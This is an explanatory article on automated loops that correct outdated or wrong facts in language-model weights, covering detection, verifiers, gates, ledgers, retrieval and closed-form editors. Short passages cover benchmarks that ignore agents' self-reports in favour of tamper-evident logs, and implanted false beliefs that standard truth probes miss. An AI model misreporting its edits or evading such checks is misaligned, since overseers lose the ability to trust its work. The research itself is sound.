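# Language models that correct their own stored facts behind automated checks

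## What a self-editing loop does

A self-editing loop corrects factual errors in what a language model has learned, without retraining the model from scratch. The model, or software that runs around it, finds an error in the model's answers, changes the model's internal numbers to correct it, tests the changed version and keeps it only if it passes. The loop then moves on to the next error. No person approves each correction, so a bad one stays in the model if the tests miss it.

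### Weights and stored knowledge

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Repeating that step produces sentences. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network predicts its training text well. After that they normally stay fixed, so what a user types affects only the answers in that conversation.

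Stored knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT completes a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands with "Seattle". The paper represents such a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). Its experiments suggest that the model recalls such facts in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which process each position in the text separately.

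In this picture, a weight matrix W works like a lookup table. It takes in a vector k that stands for the subject and produces a vector v that carries the attribute, so that Wk = v. Changing the fact means finding an adjustment Δ for which (W + Δ)k equals a new vector, while the vectors of other subjects still produce roughly the same outputs. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) still sets up the problem this way. The same matrix serves many subjects and has no separate row for the Space Needle that an engineer could overwrite, so correcting one fact can disturb others.

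An edit changes the weights, or adds a small module, to alter a specific fact or behaviour. The added module is usually a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") module, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes the original m × n matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is much smaller than m or n. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against about 16.8 million in W₀, so the module fits in a small separate file. An operator can add BA into W₀ so that answering takes no extra computation, and can subtract it later to recover W₀.

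### Why a model states wrong or outdated facts

Some errors arise because facts change after a model's training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for working out when that text ends, notes that developers rarely make major updates to a model, so its knowledge cutoff stays fixed until the next release. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on text from 2022 that has to say in 2025 who leads a company. It may repeat the former chief executive's name or invent one, as fluently as it gives a correct answer. The paper defines a fact as having drifted when the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the recorded answer now, so a fact can drift even if the model never learned the old answer.

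Other errors come from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. That text contains mistakes, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors would arise even if it were flawless. Their clearest example is an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, which a model can't infer from patterns in other data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

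Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

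An error's origin affects how easily the model can correct it. When an office gets a new holder, somebody usually records the name and the date. If the model fabricated an answer about an obscure person, there may be very little text to correct it from.

### One fact, followed through the loop

In March, Dana Whitlock retired as chief executive of Orrin Marine, an invented company, and Luis Ferrer took over. A language model whose training text ends the previous autumn still names Whitlock as chief executive.

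The loop first has to detect the error. It might regularly ask the model who holds offices that change hands often and compare the answers with a dated public record, or it might collect complaints from users. An error that nothing flags stays in the model. A false alarm is arguably worse, because the loop then tries to change a fact that was right.

After detecting that Whitlock is out of date, the loop needs a source for Ferrer's name, such as the company's announcement, and a way to decide whether to trust it. It also needs to decide what the correction covers, since Whitlock is still the right answer to a question about who ran Orrin two years ago. This stage produces an edit request. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes one as a subject, a relation, and an old object with its replacement: Orrin Marine, chief executive, Whitlock → Ferrer.

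The proposer, the next part of the loop, suggests an edit. It may be a fixed algorithm, a second model, or the model that needs correcting. It might calculate an adjustment to a single matrix, or write thirty sentences about Ferrer's appointment and train a LoRA module on them.

Users keep talking to the current model, the incumbent, while the loop applies the edit to a copy, the candidate, and tests it. A verifier is any automated check that scores a proposed edit, and a loop will normally have several. For Orrin, the obvious check is whether the candidate names Ferrer when asked the question in the wording used to make the edit (efficacy). It should also name him when someone asks who runs the pump maker Orrin (generality), and still give the old answers about Orrin's headquarters and the heads of other companies (locality). Ripple effects, the other facts that must change along with the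 edited one, are harder to list in advance. For example, the candidate should no longer describe Whitlock as a serving chief executive, and it should give Ferrer's university when asked where Orrin's chief executive studied.

The gate is the rule that uses the verifier's scores to decide whether to accept an edit. In an invented example, the gate accepts an edit if the candidate names Ferrer on at least 18 of 20 rewordings and changes at most 2 of 400 unrelated answers. If the edit passes, the loop commits it and the candidate becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the loop drops the edit and nothing changes for users. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the terms proposer, gate, candidate and incumbent, and it defines a false commitment as accepting an edit that brings no improvement, even if the edit is harmless. Scores on a few hundred questions are partly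 luck, so a loop that tries thousands of edits will make some false commitments unless its gate accounts for that luck.

The loop records every decision in a ledger, which stores each edit with its evidence, its test results and the model version it was applied to. The Orrin entry would hold the announcement and its retrieval date, the LoRA file, the scores and an identifier for that day's incumbent. Dropped edits belong in the ledger too, because a reader who sees only the successes can't tell how many attempts they took. Who writes the entries also matters. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a test of how well AI agents edit the weights of other networks, computes every score from a log that its own software keeps and ignores what the agent reports about itself. It also chains the entries cryptographically, so altering an old one would break the chain.

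After a commit, the next edit is made to the already edited model, which is called sequential editing. A correction about a shipping firm next week may weaken the one about Orrin, so the loop keeps testing the model with questions about Ferrer for as long as the edit is in place. The model may also start to fail these tests simply because Ferrer has left.

If the announcement turns out to be a hoax, the loop or its operator has to roll back the edit. Rollback means removing one or more committed edits and restoring the earlier behaviour. With a separate LoRA module, this can be as simple as detaching a file, but it is much harder once forty later edits have been written on top of the bad one.

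### From proof to tests

The idea of a machine that changes itself only after a check is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that is free to change all of its own code, on the condition that it first proves the change will do it good. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its running time:

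u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. The search routine generates rewriting programs, each paired with a candidate proof that running the program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the routine finds a valid proof, the machine runs the paired program, which may replace everything, including the search routine.

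A successful proof also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting, because leaving the code as it is would include continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. From this Schmidhuber derives that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. But the machine must pass over every improvement it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, and many others have proofs too long for a real computer to find.

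For a language model, the practical obstacle comes much sooner, because nobody can write down axioms that would prove a change to a few thousand weights makes the model more useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. An extra testing tool that sounds like an improvement may in practice confuse a coding agent (a program in which a language model writes and runs software). The system therefore rewrites its own code and measures each new version on programming tasks. It changes only the software around the language model, which stays frozen, so the model's stored knowledge doesn't change. Any version that runs and can still edit code enters an archive, and later versions branch off from this archive rather than from a single current version. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in a small family of such systems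 with the Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Replacing proof with tests makes self-editing practical but weakens the guarantee behind each accepted edit. A test covers only the questions someone chose to ask at the time, whereas a Gödel machine's proof covers its whole future. Schmidhuber's machine could safely rewrite its own checker because it would first have to prove that doing so helped. A loop that relies on tests lacks that protection, so Wu and colleagues, who replace the proof with a statistical certificate, keep the tests and records in a protected layer that no edit may change.

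### Which stages each line of work automates

The first systems in this line were editors such as ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 and which writes one new fact into one weight matrix. MEMIT followed, and it writes many facts at once. These methods start at the third stage of the example because, as Elbadry and colleagues point out, somebody has to identify the outdated facts first.

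In 2025 the emphasis moved to models that produce their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model rewrites a passage into material for its own training. *ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) adds a web search to find the material. In *Autolearn* (Choi, April 2026), the model questions itself about an unfamiliar passage before training on it.

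Models that write their own weight changes, with no training step in between, appeared in November 2026. They are described in *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026). All three follow an earlier experiment in which a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, edited a much smaller one.

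| Work | What prompts an edit | Source of the right answer | How the weights change | What the automated check settles | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | A researcher's request | The request | A formula gives the new matrix | Nothing; researchers score the edit afterwards | Facts |
| Zweiger and colleagues | A passage from a dataset | The passage | Training on text the model wrote | Which kinds of text the model learns to write | Facts, visual puzzles |
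| Atreja | A topic plan, then failed quiz questions | Web search | Training on questions and answers the system wrote | What to teach next | Facts |
| Choi | Text the model predicts badly | The passage, if the model's other answers agree | Training on the model's own questions and answers | How strongly to train on each item | Facts |
| Ling and colleagues | Scores on practice problems | Answer key | The model picks weights and an operation | Whether the copy replaces the current model | Mathematics |
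| Fan and colleagues | A diagnosis of failed practice problems | Answer key | The model writes code that alters its weights | A score, after which the model submits or withdraws | Mathematics |
| Zhang and Li | Right and wrong answers to practice problems | Answer key | The model writes a program that builds a low-rank change | Which of eight candidates to merge, if any | Mathematics |

The final stages of the loop are the least automated. Atreja's system stores the source web address and retrieval time for each training example, and Zhang and Li store every accepted edit in a form that can be inspected or reversed, but people do the inspecting in both systems.

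The last column matters most for anyone who wants to fix the Orrin answer. Mathematics suits these experiments because the practice problems come with an answer key and a program can mark the results. In the Orrin case, finding the correct answer is a large part of the task. The kind of change may also differ. Marasini and colleagues build part of their benchmark on the premise that a weight edit can remove an obstacle hiding an existing skill, but that targeted editing fails to add complex knowledge the model never learned. Fan and colleagues' sessions seem to remove an obstacle, since they begin with a report on answers that ran out of room or got stuck repeating themselves. Ferrer's appointment isn't in the old weights, so the edit would have to add it. The premise doesn't rule this out, because a single name is hardly complex knowledge and the 2022 editors were built to write single names.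 But since the two kinds of change may differ, a higher mathematics score is weak evidence that the same loop could correct the Orrin answer.

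## Finding wrong beliefs and settling the right answer

The question in the Orrin loop was easy to choose, because companies often change their heads. For most of what a model has stored, nobody has a list of questions, so some researchers use the model to produce one. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examine about 100 million statements drawn from GPT-4.1 in this way. Software prompts the model for facts about one subject, picks out the new names in the answers, and prompts it about each of those. The statements are the model's beliefs only in the sense that it produces them from its weights, whether or not they are true. About 75% were accurate, well below what popular benchmarks suggest.

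Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from its weights alone, then checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The supported share fell from 94% one link away from the starting subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush, to 56% six links away, but the contradicted share never rose above 2%. So a loop that searches for errors will find few it can prove, among many beliefs that are right or can't be checked. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) offers such listings of beliefs for any model, but checking them requires outside evidence.

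### Asking the model again

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the same question several times. A model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, often misses errors that the model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent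 ones. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

If a model gives "Whitlock" a probability of 0.99, fifteen samples will all name her about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86), whether or not the answer is correct. Repeated sampling measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, so it can't reveal that Whitlock retired.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reach the same conclusion by varying the prompt, for instance shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, the models they tested changed their answers to more than half the questions, while overall accuracy barely changed. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, most errors persisted across prompts. The detectors they tested tracked consistency, not correctness. The paper lists outdated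 information among the causes of persistent errors, so a loop that relies on such detectors could miss the outdated facts it is meant to fix.

A second model helps, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But two models that finished training before Ferrer's appointment will probably both answer Whitlock.

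### Confidence, stated and internal

A loop can also use the model's own rating of its confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. Its average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and the AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.471, where 0.5 is chance. Frontier models also state wrong answers confidently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) counts 167 wrong answers by models from six laboratories, 72% of them stated with a confidence of 80 or more. That share falls to about half when the answers are scored differently.

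One difficulty is that models favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), confidence in one cluster of wrong answers was near zero when a user supplied them and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. A self-correction loop might therefore work better if it presented the model's old answer as someone else's. Calibration training also helps. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it raised the share of correct answers among those stated at 0.7 confidence or above from 24% to 78%.

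A detector can read the network's internal activity instead of asking the model. A probe is a small classifier that uses this activity, recorded while the network processes an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. Probes easily learn shortcuts, such as relying on the answer's length. To block these, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, appended "True" or "False" to every answer and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word fitted. Right answers are then split evenly between the two classes, as are wrong answers, so length alone predicts nothing. On three small models, probes trained on trivia questions scored an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on fresh questions from the same collection. They scored about as well on a second set (0.68 to 0.74) but worse on one about obscure subjects (0.57 to 0.68). More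 varied training data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets made them robust.

Probes catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one question set and tested it on another. It scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, and 0.86 to 0.92 on other errors. Combining the probe with a second model's internal signals raised every score on self-consistent errors.

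A deeper limit, though, may be that a model's internal state can represent a thoroughly absorbed error in the same way as knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents asserting false facts. Standard truth probes classified those facts as true. Probes built to find implanted facts caught most of them but missed the most plausible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a related effect in a model trained to accept facts from a marked part of its prompt. The internal readout gave no sign that the facts were false.

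### What the impossibility result says

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a better detector could escape these limits. In their setup, there is a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. An adversary picks one as the real world, K, and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats, as long as each eventually appears. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to a given possible world and whether the language model would produce it. After each new statement, it guesses whether G, the set of everything the model produces, lies entirely inside K. If G doesn't, the model hallucinates. The detector has unlimited computing power but gets no feedback on its guesses, and it succeeds if they are all correct from some point on.

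The theorem is that a detector can succeed for a given list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real one from the same stream of true statements. In 1980, Dana Angluin determined which lists make this possible, and very few do.

From true examples alone, a detector can't tell a false statement from a true one that hasn't come up yet. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some n. The language model asserts every statement. An adversary, who chooses the examples, repeats statement 1 until the detector declares a hallucination, which it must eventually do because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the pair until the detector declares a hallucination again, then adds statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so the language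 model was right all along, yet the detector has wrongly declared a hallucination infinitely many times.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which world i contains the multiples of i, and they state that no detector exists for it. That seems to be a slip. The smallest number in the stream eventually gives the world away, so detection is possible there. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

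Detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds if the stream covers false statements as well as true ones, each with a correct label. The method is almost trivial. It declares a hallucination whenever the language model produces a statement that is labelled false in the stream.

A correction loop needs more than this. The method determines only whether the model makes errors somewhere, and it can't react until it has seen an error labeled as one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong. The theorem still allows a detector that is usually right, because "impossible" here means that no method works against every adversary. Its practical lesson is that a detector needs evidence about what is false, such as a dated record of Whitlock's departure.

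### Checking against sources and databases

Automated fact-checkers use outside evidence. Most split a text into short claims, search for evidence on each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several variants: SAFE runs web searches for every individual fact, VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, and FaStFact skips the search when its confidence is already high. Splitting can lose errors before they are checked. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a criticism by VeriScore's developers that an earlier relevance filter also threw out many checkable claims. A loop of short questions, asked one at a time, avoids most of these losses.

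Checkers do best when they are given the right document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a document supported a statement. The researchers found that 6.7% of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Cleaning the test data raised the score of the best model they ranked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 76.0 to 86.0 out of 100 without worked examples in the prompt. The score is macro F1, an average that weights supported and unsupported statements equally. Published accuracy figures for fact-checkers are therefore off by several points.

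When the checker has to find its own evidence, the error that matters most to a loop is passing an unsupported claim as supported. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on two sets of claims from long answers. Without search, Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed 89% of the unsupported claims on one set and 90% on the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69% and 42%. Training Qwen3-8B to group related claims and search only when unsure greatly reduced its error rates, but it still passed 42% and 36% of the unsupported claims.

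Specialised material is harder still to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on claims from AI-written research reports. Four older search pipelines, including SAFE and VeriScore, got between 52.5% and 58.5% right. DeepFact-Eval, an agent that reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, reached 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so today's best checkers may well do better.

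Human judgement is an unreliable standard for settling the right answer. PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of Huang and colleagues' hidden test claims, even in their own fields. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), VeriScore agreed with human annotators on 69% of scientific claims, and the annotators often disagreed with one another.

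For facts like Orrin's chief executive, a loop can compare the model's answers with a database that is updated over time, instead of with free text. Drift, as Elbadry and colleagues define it, appears as a changed row, and the loop can use each changed row to choose what to ask the model. The method catches errors the model makes consistently, because the evidence is newer than the weights. Its weakness is coverage. Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects in Saeed and Razniewski's crawl. For 28.2% of the subjects without articles, their search found no web evidence that met their quality standard. Rows can also be out of date or wrong, and some mismatches will be two names for the same person.

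### Settling the replacement

Showing that "Whitlock" is wrong doesn't show that "Ferrer" is right. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, opens with nearly the same case. A passage names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today. It is right if the question is who held the office according to the passage. An edit request for Orrin should therefore include dates: Whitlock until March, Ferrer from March, and the day the loop last confirmed this.

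Good checkers also make mistakes on dates. Zheng and colleagues found that the trained checker got 85.1% of its high-confidence claims right, 80.4% of its low-confidence ones, and only 67.3% of those in between. They suggest that medium-confidence claims look deceptively familiar. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages that contain both years.

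A source's authority depends on the question. Orrin's own announcement is about the best source for who runs Orrin, but a poor one for whether its pumps are reliable. Counting sources is no substitute for judging their authority because, as Huang's review points out, several retrieved pages may derive from one article, and several generated accounts may repeat one memorised error. Ten news items rewritten from one hoax press release count as one source, so a loop should trace reports to their origin before counting them. A model's own text can also come back as evidence and let a wrong edit pass the checks.

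Leaving this judgement to the model would be risky. The review describes experiments in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was the only outside account they saw. Labelling each passage with its source helps only a little. In one system, the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one question set, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. Explicit rules seem safer, such as a list of acceptable sources for each relation and a requirement that two of them be independent.

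When sources conflict, the loop should first check whether they describe the same date, since many conflicts are only differences in date. For the rest, Huang and colleagues' procedure for maintaining their benchmark is a reasonable model. A checker that disagrees with the recorded answer has to submit evidence, and an auditor changes the record only if the new evidence is stronger than the old. The specialists who managed 60.8% alone reached 90.9% after three rounds of auditing checkers this way, so comparing two written arguments is evidently easier than researching a claim from scratch.

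Some questions have no settled answer. If the loop can't settle a question, it should leave the weights unchanged and record why. Huang and colleagues label claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, then merge the last two when they score accuracy. That is harmless in a benchmark, but a loop that merged them would search for replacements for inconclusive claims, where none exist. The most common cause of ambiguity in Seo and colleagues' data, at 38%, was missing or indirect context, such as a document that gives only part of a person's name. Another 30% came from wording that allows more than one reading.

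### What base rates do to a loop

Suppose a model holds 100,000 beliefs, of which 5% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest:

- true alarms: 5,000 × 0.80 = 4,000
- false alarms: 95,000 × 0.05 = 4,750

More than half of the 8,750 flags are on beliefs that were right, even though this is a good detector. A detector with those rates would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.875, higher than any of Bhandari and colleagues' probes.

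Suppose the loop finds the right answer for every true alarm and a different, and therefore wrong, answer for every false alarm. A gate that checks only whether the candidate states the new answer can pass all 8,750 edits. The loop then removes 4,000 errors and adds 4,750, so the number of wrong beliefs rises from 5,000 to 5,750.

The assumption about false alarms is pessimistic, because a loop that looks up the answer will often find the belief the model already has and drop the request. But that lookup is itself a check of the replacement, so its value depends on how many wrong replacements it lets through. The table is calculated for a check that accepts 90% of correct replacements, so 3,600 of the 4,000 real errors get fixed. The middle three rows use the rates at which Zheng and colleagues' checkers passed unsupported claims on the first of their two sets.

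| Check on the replacement | Wrong replacements passed | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong beliefs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 5,750 |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89% | 3,600 | 4,236 | 5,636 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 3,600 | 3,268 | 4,668 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B with search | 42% | 3,600 | 1,975 | 3,375 |
| A hypothetical strict check | 10% | 3,600 | 475 | 1,875 |

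On these numbers, the loop does more good than harm if the check passes fewer than about 76% of wrong replacements (3,600 ÷ 4,750). Even a mediocre checker meets that threshold if it can search. The borrowed rates are only a rough guide, because a replacement for a short fact differs from a claim in a long answer. The calculation also assumes that the check is independent of whatever flagged the stored fact. If both rely on the same hoax announcement, the check will pass nearly every wrong replacement that came from it, however well it scored on a benchmark.

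The share of beliefs that are wrong matters just as much. If it were 25%, the most that Ghosh and colleagues' accuracy figure allows, the same detector would raise 20,000 true alarms and 3,750 false ones, and even the loop with no check would do far more good than harm. At 1.2%, the share that Saeed and Razniewski could refute, it would raise 960 true alarms and 4,940 false ones. A loop can find a higher share of errors by choosing which beliefs to check. Beliefs about who holds an office, checked just after the public record has changed, should be wrong far more often than a random sample of the model's stored beliefs.

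## Choosing whether and how to edit the weights

Once the loop has settled that Ferrer replaced Whitlock, it can put the announcement in an external store instead of changing the weights. When a user asks about Orrin Marine, software searches the store and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model reads Ferrer's name and doesn't need to recall it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short.

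The model can also abstain. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) mentions systems that decline to answer when the retrieved sources conflict or are out of date. Abstaining suits the period after Whitlock has left but before a successor is confirmed, when the loop has detected that the stored answer is wrong but has nothing to replace it with.

### Editing against retrieval

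*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for comparing the options on real changes. The researchers compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024, and turned each changed or added fact into a question with an answer. They gave the resulting 506,035 question-answer pairs to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in eight batches. After each batch, they tested the models on the original questions, rewordings, versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate, and questions about facts that should have stayed the same. They also asked two-step questions that joined two of the updates.

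Retrieval scored best on everything except the two-step questions, where no method did well. It was nearly perfect on the original questions, but those were in the store word for word, so the scores on rewordings (78.6%) and character voices (66.2%) are more informative. Answering with retrieval took up to twice as long. ROME and MEMIT, editing methods from 2022 and 2023, broke the model within a few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in a side copy of one weight matrix, avoided that but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits. Ordinary LoRA training matched or beat these specialised methods, and lasted much longer when the researchers blended the LoRA weights after each batch.

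Two-step questions are hard for retrieval because they leave out the middle step. In one example from the benchmark, podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after doesn't include the word "iPod", so a search for similar text can easily miss the second fact. The software found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even when it did, the models usually failed to combine them. Current models can search again after reading a first result, so they probably do much better.

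Later work mostly supports the ranking. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight editor it tested. But newer editors keep working through more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests two of them on two models through 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, and only one editor's performance dropped sharply near the end, on one of the models.

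*In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares retrieval with writing facts into the weights, using facts that the models mostly lacked. Retrieval gave correct answers to 97% to 99% of the questions. Writing the facts into the weights gave 82% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 90% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and doing both gave 98% to 99%. The prompt was 75 tokens long without retrieval and 90 to 827 tokens long with it. Retrieval was this accurate because each entry in the store was one clean sentence, and it missed more when the entries were longer chunks of text.

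Even when the search succeeds, the model may still give its stored answer. According to *PromptCD* (2026), larger and more heavily trained models favor their stored answers more strongly over corrections in the prompt. LightEdit, described in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), counters this by lowering the probability of the old answer's first token (for example, "Whit"). A small classifier first checks whether the retrieved fact is relevant to the question, and if it isn't, the model answers as usual. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7% of the original questions and 81.4% of rewordings, and it left 97.8% of unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit, which edits the weights, scored 71.4%, 64.1% and 53.3% on the same measures.

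A store can also go out of date. If it holds both Orrin's announcement and an old company profile that names Whitlock, the search may return the profile. Li and colleagues' system, ERASE, looks for related entries whenever a document arrives, and a language model decides whether to confirm, keep, retire or rewrite each one. This raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with one model and 6 to 10 with another, but there was no clear gain when the system had to infer a change that no document stated. A wrong change to the store misleads users just as a wrong weight edit would, so these changes need automated checks too.

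Retrieval looks like the sensible default for a fact like Orrin's chief executive. The weights can also hold only a limited amount of knowledge. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits per parameter, or roughly two gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Editing makes more sense when the model has to run without a store to search, or when it needs the fact halfway through its reasoning and nothing in the question would prompt a search.

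### Calculating an edit with a formula

Closed-form editors calculate the weight change directly instead of training the model. They treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table in which the first of two matrices computes a key and the second, W₀, turns the key into a value. Editors usually change W₀ in a few early or middle layers, chosen by tracing which parts of the network most affect the answer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers the best-known methods.

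To store Ferrer as the chief executive, the editor runs a prompt such as "The chief executive of Orrin Marine is" through the model. The key k is the input that W₀ receives at the last token of the company's name. To find the target value v, the editor keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output at that token using gradient descent, which improves a set of numbers in small steps, until the model is likely to continue with "Luis Ferrer". The formula then gives the change Δ to W₀.

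With several edits, the keys form the columns of a matrix K and the target values the columns of V. K₀ and V₀ hold keys and values that the model already has and should keep. The editor chooses Δ to minimise

L(Δ) = λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The λ₁ term measures how far the edited matrix misses the new values, and the λ₂ term measures how far it moves the old ones. Since W₀K₀ = V₀, the λ₂ term reduces to λ₂‖ΔK₀‖². Write R = V − W₀K for the gap between the target values and the current ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

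Δ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ) = λ₁RKᵀ

and therefore

Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The preservation matrix K₀K₀ᵀ doesn't depend on the new facts, so an engineer can compute it once and reuse it.

As a small example of the formula, suppose W₀ is a single row of two weights, (0, 0), so its output is one number. The preservation matrix is the identity, which means the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) should both keep their output of 0. Both coefficients are 1. The edit is meant to change the output for the key (1, 0) to 1.

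- The gap R is 1 − 0 = 1.
- KKᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding the identity gives a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose inverse has entries ½ and 1.
- Δ is therefore (1, 0) times that inverse, or (0.5, 0).

The edited matrix outputs 0.5 for the key (1, 0). The edit sets a target of 1 for this key, but the key is also on the list to preserve, which sets a target of 0. Because the two terms in the objective have equal coefficients, the best output is halfway between the targets. Its total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while an output of 0 or 1 would have a penalty of 1.

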